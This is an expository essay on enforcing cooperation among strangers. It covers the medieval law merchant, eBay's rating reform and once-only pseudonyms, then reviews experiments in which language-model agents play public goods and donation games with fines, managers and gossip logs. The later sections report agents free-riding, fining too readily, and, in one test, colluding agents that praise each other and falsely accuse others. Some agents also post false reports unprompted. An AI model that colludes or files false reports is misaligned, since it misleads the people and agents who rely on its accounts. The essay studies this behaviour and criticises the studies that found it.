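In the model, traders meet a new partner every round and never meet the same one twice. They know nothing about a partner's past, so without help they always cheat, however patient they are. The remedy is a judge, or *law merchant*, who keeps records and hears complaints but has no police. Each round has six steps:

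1. Before trading, each partner can pay the judge to find out whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
2. The partners trade, and each either deals honestly or cheats.
3. A victim can pay to complain, but only if he made the query in step 1.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge orders the cheat to pay damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses.
6. The judge permanently records any refusal. A cheat who pays leaves no mark.

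The donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 shows why each trader follows the rules. If both partners are honest, each gains 2 per round. Suppose a query and a complaint each cost 0.5, and damages are 1.2. A cheats B, and B complains.

If A refuses to pay, nobody will deal with it again, and it loses 1.5 in every later round (the 2 from trading less the query fee). Paying 1.2 is worthwhile if A expects at least 0.8 further rounds, which requires a γ of at least 0.44. B can then count on A to pay, so it spends 0.5 on the complaint and collects 1.2. This leaves B with a gain of 0.7, whereas in most of the earlier examples it had nothing to gain by reporting A. Cheating gains A 1 but then costs it 1.2, so A does better to be honest.

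It is harder to get traders to make the query. When everybody is honest, checking a partner's record looks like a waste of money, and each trader would like to leave it to others. But a trader who skips the query can't complain if he is cheated, and his partner knows he skipped it. The partner will cheat him or refuse to trade, so the trader saves 0.5 but loses a trade worth 2. Milgrom and colleagues describe this as bundling a service that traders want for themselves with one that the community needs.

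The judge can't deter cheating simply by raising the damages. With a γ of 0.8, A's future trade is worth 6. An order to pay 2 would deter A, but A would refuse to pay 7 because that is more than the future trade is worth. B would foresee this and not bother to complain, so A could cheat without the judge hearing about it.

Within that limit, the system can work even when costs are high. In one example, a discount factor of 0.9 is enough even though cheating pays seven times as much as an honest trade, a query costs a third of the profit from an honest trade, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half of any payment is lost before it reaches the victim.

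But a dishonest judge could demand a bribe from an honest trader by threatening to report a debt the trader doesn't have. Traders can resist if they all expect that anyone who pays once will face the same demand forever. They then refuse and stop making queries, so the judge loses his fee. In the example above, this raises the required γ from 0.44 to 0.63, because a less patient trader would pay a small bribe, cheat once and leave.

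Milgrom and colleagues thought the hardest bribe to prevent would be one a real cheat paid the judge to conceal an unpaid judgment. The cheat could make 2.5 from one more victim and share it with the judge. Milgrom and colleagues did not solve this problem.

### Did merchants really manage without courts?

The model shows that merchants could have enforced contracts this way, but whether they did is disputed. Milgrom and colleagues acknowledge that merchants at the Champagne fairs didn't have to make queries. Instead, the fair's authorities kept out anyone who wasn't in good standing, and they could lock up a merchant caught cheating while he was still at the fair. The judge in the model lacks these powers.

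Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, conclude that public institutions rather than private arrangements enforced contracts at the fairs. Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* adds that some research casts doubt on whether the law merchant ever existed as a legal code. The Champagne fairs are therefore weak evidence that a shared record can replace a court.

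*Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (Avner Greif, 1989) makes a similar argument about the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the 11th century and employed one another as overseas agents. Greif argued that they spread news of dishonest agents in their business letters, and that the whole group then refused to employ those agents. There was no judge or central record, so each trader depended on what his correspondents chose to tell him.

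Edwards and Ogilvie challenged this account too. They argued that Greif's examples don't show a coalition acting together against anyone, and that the traders used the courts to enforce agency agreements. Greif replied that many of the legal cases they cited had nothing to do with long-distance trade, where he still thought the courts played only a marginal part. The letters may not settle the matter, because traders would have had few boycotts or lawsuits to write about if the threat of either had worked perfectly.

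### Why a victim might protect the cheat

B complained to the law merchant because it expected damages. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, ask whether B would report A without the prospect of damages. In their main example, A, B and C meet in pairs at random times, and outsiders don't know when a pair meets or what happens. Players can show one another evidence of past meetings or withhold some of it, but they can't forge it.

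At each meeting, both partners choose how much effort to make. An effort of a costs a² and gives the other partner a + a². If both make this effort, each nets a. A partner who does nothing while the other works gets a + a². The gain from cheating, a², grows with the level of effort, so more ambitious cooperation needs a stronger threat to deter cheating.

Suppose the players discount the future so that all of a pair's later meetings together count as much as one meeting today. If A cheats B and only B punishes A, A gains a² today and loses a in the future, so the pair can sustain an effort, a, of at most 1. If C were certain to punish A as well, A would lose 2a, and effort could rise to 2.

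But C has to hear about it from B. Suppose everyone is cooperating at an effort of 1.25 when A cheats B, and B then meets C. If B reports A, B and C exclude A for good. They then have only each other to lose, so they can sustain an effort of only 1. B nets 1 today and another 1 from later meetings, for a total of 2.

If B keeps quiet, C will work at 1.25, believing that B still has two relationships to protect. B can then collect 1.25 + 1.25², or about 2.81, while doing nothing in return. B therefore hides what A did and cheats C.

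The same temptation exists at any effort above 1. Ali and Miller prove that in a group of any size, permanent exclusion does no better than leaving each pair to police itself. The problem is that B has less reason to behave once A is gone, and C doesn't know that. B neither fears A nor objects to C punishing A. Victims in Kandori's anonymous groups were tempted to do the opposite and keep giving so that cooperation would last longer.

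Forgiveness makes reporting worthwhile because B still has a future with A to protect if A will eventually return. If B cheated C, B might itself be in disgrace when A comes back. Ali and Miller show that temporary exclusion does strictly better than permanent exclusion if the players are patient enough or the group is large enough. With the discounting in this example, four players are enough.

Each cheat returns on a separate, random date. If the whole group forgave everyone at once, as in Ellison's lottery, B's punishment would end when A's did, and the scheme would do no better than separate pairs.

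A public record of meetings would also help. If C can see that A and B met on Monday, and B won't show what happened, C can assume the worst. B then has no reason to withhold the evidence, so permanent exclusion works again. However, this requires evidence of what the partners did. If the log shows only that they met, A and B will both claim that the meeting went well. For software agents, a log of who contacted whom would therefore be much less useful than one that also recorded what each delivered.

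### Retaliatory ratings on eBay

Buyers on eBay had a simpler reason to keep quiet, because the seller could retaliate. Until spring 2007, the buyer and seller in each transaction could rate each other positive, neutral or negative, and eBay published each rating immediately. Buyers usually paid before sellers shipped, so sellers had most of the opportunities to cheat. But about 65% of users had both bought and sold, and an angry seller's rating could hurt a buyer's own sales later.

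*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) reports that eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, was already urging users in 1998 to leave negative ratings when warranted, apparently because many feared getting one in return.

Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013), in *Engineering Trust*, analysed about 700,000 transactions from seven countries and found clear signs of retaliation. The correlation between the buyer's and seller's ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second, but only 0.35 when the buyer did. When both ratings were bad, the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who left a negative rating typically did so within a day of receiving a negative one, but took about three days if the buyer's rating had been positive.

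Few complaints appeared in the ratings. Two-thirds of rated users had a perfect score. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of transactions. The estimate depends on assumptions about why people stayed silent, but even half of it would far exceed the 1 or 2% of ratings that were bad in the American and German samples.

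Reciprocity was also useful, because sellers often promised a good rating in return for one, which got successful trades onto the record. Any reform that stopped retaliation might also stop people from reporting that a trade had gone well. Bolton and colleagues, who were advising eBay, compared two proposals. One was to hide both ratings until both parties had submitted them or the deadline had passed. The other was to keep the old ratings and add a more detailed one that only buyers could give and that sellers couldn't see in time to retaliate.

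Other websites offered some evidence about hidden ratings. On MercadoLivre, eBay's Brazilian site, 18.7% of buyers' ratings were bad, compared with 1.4% on the American site. Brazil also had different postal and payment services, so hidden ratings can't explain the whole difference. RentACoder, where programmers bid for jobs, provides a better comparison because it switched from open to hidden ratings in 2005. The correlation between the two parties' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but the average rating hardly changed, and programmers received fewer ratings than before.

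Bolton and colleagues then tested both proposals on 192 students in Cologne. Each market ran for 60 rounds. In every round, three buyers bid for a seller's product, the winner paid, and the seller chose what quality to deliver, from 0 to 100%. Because the winner always paid, sellers had no honest reason to give a buyer a bad rating.

| Rating system | Buyers who left a rating | Sellers who left a rating | Total gains compared with the old system |
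|---|---|---|---|
| Old eBay system | 80% | 60% | – |
| Both ratings hidden | 68% | 34% | 16% higher (could be chance) |
| Old system plus a buyers-only rating | 77% | 57% | 27% higher |

Under both new systems, buyers gave harsher ratings to sellers who delivered middling quality. Only the buyers-only rating clearly raised average quality and prices, without much reducing the number of people who left ratings. eBay adopted this version. In the experiment, though, quality collapsed under all three systems towards the end of the game, when sellers had no more customers to impress.

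The law merchant gave victims a reason to complain by paying them, whereas eBay's reform worked mostly by removing the penalty for complaining. Buyers still received nothing for leaving a rating, and in the experiment each rating cost them a little money, but most left one anyway. When reporting is safe and takes little money or effort, people may need much less incentive than we would expect from models in which B is entirely selfish.

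### Starting again under a new name

A bad rating deters A only if A has to keep its name. Friedman and Resnick study a group with a perfect public record of everything done under each name. The players meet at random and play a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. In every round, some players leave and the same number of new ones arrive.

If nobody can change names, the group can cooperate almost fully by refusing to deal with anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. This fails when members can change names freely, because someone who cheats on Monday can return on Tuesday under a new name and look like any other newcomer.

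The group can deter A by making newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer has to give to established players, who sometimes give nothing back. On eBay, sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods. Online traders of *Magic* cards expected the person without a reputation to post his card first.

The dues have to be just large enough to cancel the gain of 1 that A makes by cheating and starting again. If 10% of the players leave each round, established players have to exploit newcomers about 58% of the time. This wastes about 5% of what full cooperation would earn, because a newcomer who gives and gets nothing back loses more than the established player gains.

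| Players leaving each round | How often established players exploit newcomers | Share of the gains lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 58% | 5% |
| 20% | 69% | 11% |

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does much better than this in a large group where players occasionally make mistakes. A group could trust newcomers after a round in which nobody cheated, since none of them could be a cheater using a new name. Such rounds are rare in a large group because somebody makes a mistake in nearly every round.

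An entry fee could replace the dues, but a single fee rarely suits everyone. With 10% turnover, a lifetime of cooperation is worth about 10. If rich players care a hundredth as much about money as poor ones do, a fee that stops the rich from cheating and re-registering would have to be more than 100, and no poor player would pay that much to join.

Friedman and Resnick propose a name that each person can obtain only once. An intermediary checks who is applying and signs a certificate for a new name without seeing the name. Friedman and Resnick compare this to signing the outside of an envelope containing carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the letter inside. The holder stays anonymous but can't get a second certificate after ruining the first name's reputation. People can still take part under ordinary names, but nobody trusts them.

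This problem is worse for software agents. Whoever runs A can restart it under a new name in seconds, or run a hundred copies at once, so C learns very little from an empty record. C would be wise to treat every new agent as a possible cheat and pay it only after it delivers.

Agents that exist only for a job or two don't last long enough to earn trust by first accepting poor treatment as newcomers. By Friedman and Resnick's formula, once more than about 38% of the players leave each round, even exploiting newcomers every time isn't enough to deter cheating. The reputation would then have to belong to the person or company that runs the agents. A once-only certificate would also have to go to the operator, since an agent can be copied and checking one copy wouldn't reveal how many others exist.

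### A public register of AI agents

*ERC-8004: Trustless Agents* (2025) is a proposed standard for keeping shared records about AI agents on Ethereum, a public blockchain. It defines three registers. The first gives each agent an identifier that points to a file describing its services. The second stores ratings from clients, and the third stores the results of checks by outside validators.

Anyone can rate an agent except its owner and the operators the owner has approved. This rule doesn't stop an owner from opening other accounts to rate the agent highly or its rivals poorly. The specification acknowledges that people can use fake identities to inflate ratings, and leaves it to others to work out which raters to trust. The register can show that a description belongs to a particular agent, but it can't guarantee that the agent works as described.

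The register therefore makes reports easy to find but doesn't make them reliable. It has no equivalent of the law merchant, who investigated each complaint before ordering anyone to pay. A cheat can register again for the price of a transaction. An owner can also transfer an agent's identifier, so a buyer could acquire a good reputation that another operator earned.

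## Language-model agents that can fine each other

Even a perfect register deters A only if somebody acts on it. Traders can refuse to deal with A, but in a public goods game somebody has to pay to fine a free rider. Several research groups have given language-model agents the option to pay for fines in games where everyone can see what everyone else contributed, so if free riders go unpunished, a lack of information can't be the reason.

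### Choosing to join a group that can fine you

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of the same model play a 15-round game. At the start of each round, every agent joined either a sanctioning group, whose members could reward and fine one another, or a group without those powers. Each agent then decided how many of 20 tokens to put in its group's pot. The software multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally among the group's members.

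Every agent also received another 20 tokens. After seeing what each member had contributed, agents in the sanctioning group could spend these tokens on one another or keep them. One token bought a reward of 1 or a fine of 3. Each agent earned 40 per round if nobody contributed or imposed fines, and 52 if everybody contributed everything.

The agents couldn't send messages, and the software reshuffled their identifiers every round. As in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, they could therefore punish only the current round's contributions, and none could build a reputation. (Reasoning models may cooperate more readily when a good reputation benefits them.) The prompts explained the rules but didn't tell agents what to aim for.

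The experiment ran from January to March 2025. It compared ordinary chat models with *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. One of these, o3-mini, has three settings for how much reasoning it does. The game is modelled on a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, which is also the source of the human figures.

| Players | Model version | Average contribution (out of 20) | Joined the sanctioning group | Fines per reward | Average earnings per round |
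|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | – | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2024 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high | January 2025 | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | January 2025 | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
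| o3-mini, low | January 2025 | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The four chat models contributed an average of 15.4 tokens, and the five reasoning-model versions averaged 9.5. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the results into four patterns. All the chat models were "increasingly cooperative". The o1-mini agents were "increasingly defecting", and their contributions eventually fell to zero. With o3-mini on its low and medium settings, contributions stayed at around 10 tokens whatever happened. With o1-preview and o3-mini on high, contributions rose and fell, but these two versions had only one run each, while the others had five.

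The paper compares models that differ in many ways besides reasoning, although its title implies that reasoning is to blame. Within o3-mini, where only the amount of reasoning changed, contributions rose from 9.3 to 12.6 as reasoning increased. Earnings fell because the agents also imposed more fines.

The agents explained each decision in writing, and GPT-4o classified the explanations. When deciding what to contribute, agents in the increasingly cooperative groups appealed to cooperation in 92% of their explanations, compared with 28% in the increasingly defecting groups. One o1-mini agent, which could have joined the other group, wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff because its group had no way to enforce contributions. In 27% of their explanations for choosing a group, the o1-mini agents mentioned wanting to keep things simple, which the cooperative agents almost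 never did. Something other than these stated reasons may have driven the models' choices.

### Rewards where people would use fines

Every model rewarded more than it fined, the reverse of what people did in the 2006 experiment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say this raises doubts about whether the models understand deterrence.

In this game, fines deter free riding more cheaply than rewards do. In a group of seven, an agent that contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens gains 15.4 tokens. The other six can cancel that gain by spending a total of 5.1 tokens on fines, less than one each. To achieve the same with rewards, they have to give each contributor 15.4 tokens more than a free rider would get every round, whereas the threat of fines costs nothing in rounds where nobody free rides.

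The ratios in the table don't show how much the agents spent, but the amounts can be calculated from their average earnings. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while each token spent on a fine lowers the group's total by 4. With no fines, the Llama agents' contributions would have earned them an average of 51.2 per round. They earned 46.8, which implies that each spent about 1.1 tokens per round on fines. At 0.06 fines per reward, each must also have given away about 18 tokens per round in rewards, almost its whole budget.

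Rewards on that scale could deter free riding, since an agent that contributed nothing and lost all of them would lose more than the 15.4 it saved. This works only if the others withhold rewards from free riders and keep rewarding contributors. Any agent could earn more by keeping its 20 tokens instead of giving rewards, which is again second-order free riding.

Fines can be expensive, as they were for o3-mini agents at the high setting. These agents' contributions would have earned them 47.5 tokens per round without fines, but they earned 37.0, less than if nobody had contributed or fined. The difference implies that each agent spent about 2.6 tokens per round on fines.

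The experiment never removed the sanctioning group, so it can't show that sanctions sustained contributions. Follow-up runs suggest that the strength of the fines had little effect on Llama-3.3-70B's contributions. Its agents contributed 18.8 tokens when a fine took away only 1, and 18.5 when a fine of 3 cost 3 to impose. They may simply have been inclined both to contribute and to join the group with more options. Changing the pot's multiplier, the endowment and the wording of the instructions didn't alter the basic contrast between Llama and o1-mini, though each variation was run only once.

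### A fining stage that didn't help

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared games with and without fines. The rules for contributing were the same as for Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, with 20 tokens a round for ten rounds. An agent could pay 1 token to remove 3 from another. The agents ran on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a model family from September 2024. The table gives sizes in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

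| Model size | Final contribution without fines | Final contribution with fines | Change | Who received more fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | Little difference |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | High contributors |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | Little difference |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | High contributors |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | High contributors |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | Low contributors |

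In the human data that Teo uses for comparison, fines raised final contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. Without fines, people's contributions fell over the ten rounds, while the agents' stayed level or rose, so the agents had a smaller loss to make up. But most of the agents could still have contributed much more.

Three of the six models mostly fined generous contributors. Some people do this too, and Teo attributes it to free riders taking revenge for earlier fines. Revenge doesn't explain the agents' behaviour, because the fines an agent received in one round barely correlated with those it imposed in the next (between −0.13 and 0.12). In two of the three models, high contributors also drew more fines from the first round, when there were no earlier fines to avenge.

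A simpler explanation for the missing revenge is that the agents may not have known they had been fined. The fining prompts that Teo prints list what the members contributed in the current round and what a fine costs, but not the fines an agent has received. The printed prompts for the contribution decision don't mention fines either. If the agents saw only these prompts, the threat of a fine couldn't have deterred them, and at most they could have noticed that their earnings were lower than expected.

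The small declines in the table are also hard to separate from the effect of wording. Teo called the fine a "punishment", a "deduction", a "fee" or "points" without changing its effect. In the 14-billion model, final contributions ranged from 5.9 with "points" to 10.7 with "punishment", a wider gap than any change in the table. In the 7-billion model, the "fee" version ended slightly higher than the game with no fines. No label consistently produced more cooperation across the four models tested. Teo warns that the software counted unreadable answers as zero fines, so the agents may have tried to fine more often than it recorded.

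### Agents told to punish

Fines did spread cooperation in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, where Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) told each agent in advance whether to punish. Eight agents running on Llama-3-70B, a model from April 2024, ate out in two groups of four and split the bill equally within each group. Ordering the expensive meal counted as defecting. Each agent started with one of four strategies from a 1992 model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson:

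- *Easy-going cooperators* order the cheap meal and never punish.
- *Cooperator-punishers* order the cheap meal and punish anyone who doesn't.
- *Moralists* do the same but also punish those who fail to punish.
- *Reluctant cooperators* order the expensive meal until somebody punishes them, and cooperate from then on.

Easy-going cooperators are second-order free riders, meaning they cooperate but leave the punishing to others, and the moralists' role is to stop them. After each meal, an agent compared its earnings with those of a randomly chosen agent, and the further behind it was, the more likely it was to copy that agent's strategy. The probability of switching was 73% for an agent 1 point behind and 95% for one 3 points behind.

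Warnakulasuriya and colleagues ran six simulations of ten meals each, with two starting mixes of strategies and three ways of setting the penalty:

| Penalty | Start with 2 reluctant cooperators | Start with 3 reluctant cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Left to the model | Reluctant cooperators took over by the second meal | Reluctant cooperators became dominant |
| Target loses 3, punisher loses 1 | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remained | Everyone became a moralist |
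| Target loses 6, punisher loses 1 | Everyone became a moralist | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remained |

The penalties the model set itself were apparently too weak to make defecting unprofitable. With fixed penalties, a lone reluctant cooperator facing three punishers loses at least 9 points, while each punisher loses 1. If the reluctant cooperator is then compared with one of the punishers, it almost certainly copies that punisher. Once nobody defects or fails to punish, moralists and cooperator-punishers earn the same, so either may become more common by chance.

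The agents followed their assigned strategies every time, so the simulations show that a language model can carry out an instruction to punish, and that a large enough penalty makes punishers worth copying. They can't show whether an agent would give up some of its own payoff to punish without being told to. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues call their results preliminary, and with eight agents and one run per cell, the difference between the two columns could easily be due to chance.

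### When agents fine too readily

Some agents punish often even when they are not assigned a strategy. *Outraged AI* (2025) compared how often models and people paid to punish unfair divisions. All four models tested (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, released between 2022 and January 2025) punished more often than people did. The odds that o3-mini would punish were about 12 times the human odds. The models were generally less sensitive than people to the cost of punishing. People punished more as the division became more unequal, whereas the models' rate jumped as soon as a 15–15 split became 16–14 and then stayed high.

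o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 also played the two-group game, where they rewarded more than they fined. A model's willingness to punish is therefore not fixed. An agent that can reward as well as fine may respond to a stingy partner by rewarding everyone else instead of fining that partner.

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) offered agents only fines. They told agents to maximise their own score but also asked them to consider whether punishment was "a worthwhile strategy to enforce cooperation", which may have nudged them towards it. Each four-agent group combined Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, all from 2024, and played ten rounds with a multiplier of 1.6.

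When each agent could send the others a single word before contributing, average contributions rose from 48% to 71% of the endowment, but average earnings fell from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. Each agent would have earned 200 tokens if no one in the group had ever contributed or fined. Higher contributions raise earnings in this game, so the agents must have lost far more to fines when they could talk. Madmoun and Lahlou say that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

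They also report that talking brought contributions to 100% when the multiplier was 4. But with four players, a multiplier of 4 returns every contributed token in full to the player who gave it, so contributing no longer costs anything and there is no dilemma left to solve. (The reported earnings of 480 also don't fit the rules, under which full contributions for ten rounds would earn 800, so the exact totals need some caution.)

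Fines did even worse in a marketplace. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) had 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 trade three kinds of goods for 200 rounds. They told the agents in the prompt that they had no obligation to cooperate and that their only goal was their own gain. An agent could accept a trade, take the other's goods and deliver nothing. From round 51, the experimenters added growing numbers of programmed cheats. Agents could always talk, and in one version they could also pay 1 to take 3 from another agent.

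Honest agents earned an average of 685 with fines, the lowest of the eight arrangements tested, and 1,209 with communication alone. They earned the most, 1,556, with a neutral mediator that carried out both sides of a trade.

Ng and Shen conclude that agents left the fining to others. But the market with fines had already earned far less than the market without them in the first 50 rounds (189 compared with 318), before any programmed cheats arrived. If nobody had paid for fines, the two markets should have done about equally well. Either the agents bought many fines, or the option of fining changed how they traded, or the markets differed by chance, which is possible because each arrangement had only one run.

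The agents also had less need for fines than players in a public goods game do, because they remembered how each partner had behaved and could refuse to trade with a cheat. Complaints to a judge came second to last, with 852, even though a successful complaint cost 1 and paid the victim 3. By the logic of the law merchant, victims should have been eager to complain. Ng and Shen think the filing fee and the fine for an invalid complaint put them off.

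### Newer models under a manager

The models that could fine their peers in these experiments all date from early 2025 or before. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, tested some newer models in June 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, but gave a manager the power to fine. Five agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds. Only the manager saw individual contributions, and it had separate budgets for fines and rewards.

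An agent counted as cooperating if it contributed anything. Grok 3, from February 2025, cooperated 16% of the time without a manager or messages and 100% with both. Seyedin and colleagues attribute the increase to the manager's power to punish. But in another of their experiments, messages alone raised Grok's rate to 95%, so that power can account for little of the increase. Qwen Plus went from 0% to between 56% and 76% with a manager and messages, and reached 62% with messages alone.

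Chance may also explain some of these differences. In two experiments, Seyedin and colleagues measured how often agents cooperated when they had no manager and could not send messages, with five runs per setup. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, cooperated 96% of the time in one experiment and 55.5% in the other.

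## Language-model agents with and without a public gossip log

In the experiments with fines, every agent could see what the others had contributed. In ALIGN, a framework by Zhu and colleagues, only the recipient sees whether the donor gives, and the two never meet again. The recipient then picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and posts a message of up to 150 words to a log, where everyone can read it from then on.

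### What the theory predicts

In an endless game, the earlier condition for cooperation under public monitoring, γ ≥ c/b, is also enough when only the recipient sees each act, as long as the recipient reports it truthfully to the log. Zhu and colleagues claim that without a log, the only equilibrium is for everyone to refuse every time.

The condition follows from players alternating between the two roles. A player who gives loses c now, gains b in the next round, loses c in the one after, and so on, which is worth (γb − c)/(1 − γ²) in total. A player who refuses loses nothing but never receives anything again, so its future is worth 0. Giving is therefore at least as good as refusing when γb ≥ c. The experiments used b = 5 and c = 1, so γ must be at least 0.2, and the prompts in the main runs gave γ as 0.99.

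The claim about private monitoring seems to contradict Kandori, whose contagion strategies sustain cooperation among strangers without a log. Zhu and colleagues argue that refusing saves A c and can't affect what A receives later, because only B saw the refusal, B never meets A again, and everyone else acts on public information.

But B could start a contagion by refusing the players it meets next. The proof excludes this by assuming that other agents' strategies depend only on public information, so it doesn't cover every possible strategy.

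The conclusion may still be right for the game as defined. An endless game in which no pair meets twice needs an unlimited supply of partners. If A draws its partners at random from an unlimited population, the number of agents that refuse can double every round and still be a negligible share of the population, so A has almost no chance of meeting one. In a finite group whose members keep meeting, A does meet agents that refuse, and Kandori's and Ellison's results apply.

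The proof for the gossip log also has a gap, since it omits the case of a donor who faces a recipient with a bad record. In the strategy it describes, donors refuse anyone whom a recipient has reported for refusing, whatever the reason. As under image scoring, C then damages its own record if it punishes A by refusing, so it does better to give. Readers of the log could excuse C because they can also see A's record, but the rules don't require them to.

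### An endless game of eight rounds

Nine agents can form 36 different pairs, and each run consisted of 36 pairings, so every agent played eight rounds, four of them as donor. The reported earnings confirm this, since agents that always gave had an average discounted total of 15.44, which is what eight rounds produce at these payoffs. An endless game would produce about 200.

"Infinite horizon" thus describes what the prompt told the agents, which was that rounds would continue indefinitely. In the finite version, the game stopped at the same point, but the prompt said that it had a fixed length. (A group of nine can't play forever without any pair meeting again, but the printed prompts don't mention the size of the group.)

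This makes the comparison useful, because the two versions differ mainly in what the agents believed about the game's ending. It also means the experiments show only how agents behave in the opening rounds of a game they think is endless. No agent could collect more than four reports on its own giving, so a mistaken report had little time to set off a chain of refusals.

### Cooperation with and without the log

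Zhu and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025. Every agent in a group ran on the same model and was prompted to care only about its own payoffs. The table shows how often donors gave.

| Model | No log, "endless" game | Log, "endless" game | Log, known end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% |
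| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |

All eight models gave more often when they had a gossip log. Qwen3's 69% cooperation rate has a standard error of 24 points, which is possible only if some runs reached nearly full cooperation and others almost none. That fits a game with two equilibria, one where everyone gives and one where everyone refuses, in which a group may settle on either.

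DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini also responded to γ much as the theory predicts. With a log, they gave 0% and 1% of the time, respectively, when γ was 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2, and 80% and 97% of the time when it was 0.5. In one explanation at γ = 0.5, the DeepSeek agent put the value of cooperating at about 2, which matches the formula, (0.5 × 5 − 1)/(1 − 0.25) = 2. These two models, at least, can weigh future payoffs as the deterrence inequality assumes if the prompt states γ.

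Other models didn't. GPT-4o Mini gave every time at both 0.1 and 0.5, and LLaMA 4 Maverick gave 24% of the time at 0.1 and 1% at 0.5.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more sensitive to incentives than chat models, but not less cooperative. This usefully corrects the earlier finding that reasoning models free-ride, which came from groups where no reputation could form. But the division into reasoning and chat models is questionable. They count Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B as reasoning models, while *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a smaller model from the Qwen3-Instruct series as non-reasoning.

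DeepSeek-V3.1 allows a fairer comparison because the same model ran with its thinking mode on and off. In the donation game, the results were 100% with thinking on and 94% with it off. The difference was larger in a version where both partners choose whether to give in the same round, with 100% for thinking on and 68% for thinking off.

The prompts, as well as the log, may have increased cooperation. In the runs with a log, donors read that the recipient would publish a message about them, visible to all future agents, and recipients read that they should use the log to judge whether a donor was trustworthy. In the runs without a log, donors read that nobody else would learn what they did. Agents may have cooperated partly because they were reminded that reputation mattered, much as people in Shank's experiments contributed more after a reminder of the norm.

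### Cheats and liars in the log

Zhu and colleagues then added an agent that always refused to give. The others gave it less and less as complaints about it built up. This agent never posted messages, so nobody reported the agents that refused it. The test therefore avoids the gap in the gossip proof, where an agent that punishes a cheat damages its own record.

A harder test used two colluders, who always refused to give, praised each other and accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders. The ordinary agents could sometimes catch a liar directly, because an agent that had given to a colluder would know that a report accusing it of refusing was false.

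Honest reporters also outnumbered liars. If these groups had nine members too, an honest agent's four gifts brought on average three reports from honest recipients and one from a colluder. A colluder's four refusals brought three or four complaints and at most one false compliment. The test doesn't show what would happen if liars were the majority.

Some agents posted false reports without being told to lie. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agent thanked a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused. A Qwen3 agent condemned a donor that had given, and it advised other agents not to help that donor. Neither agent had any obvious reason to deceive, so the false reports were probably mistakes, but C would have no way of telling whether they were.

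Other experiments changed what the agents could post or remember. The table shows how often donors gave in each version of the "endless" game.

| Model | Full gossip | Donors can also report on themselves | Only 0 or 1, no agreed meaning | Only 0 or 1, agreed meaning | Full gossip, no reflection memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 20% | 99% | 97% |
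| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 22% | 3% | 56% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 0% | 19% | 36% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94% | 73% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 92% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 10% | 81% | 100% |
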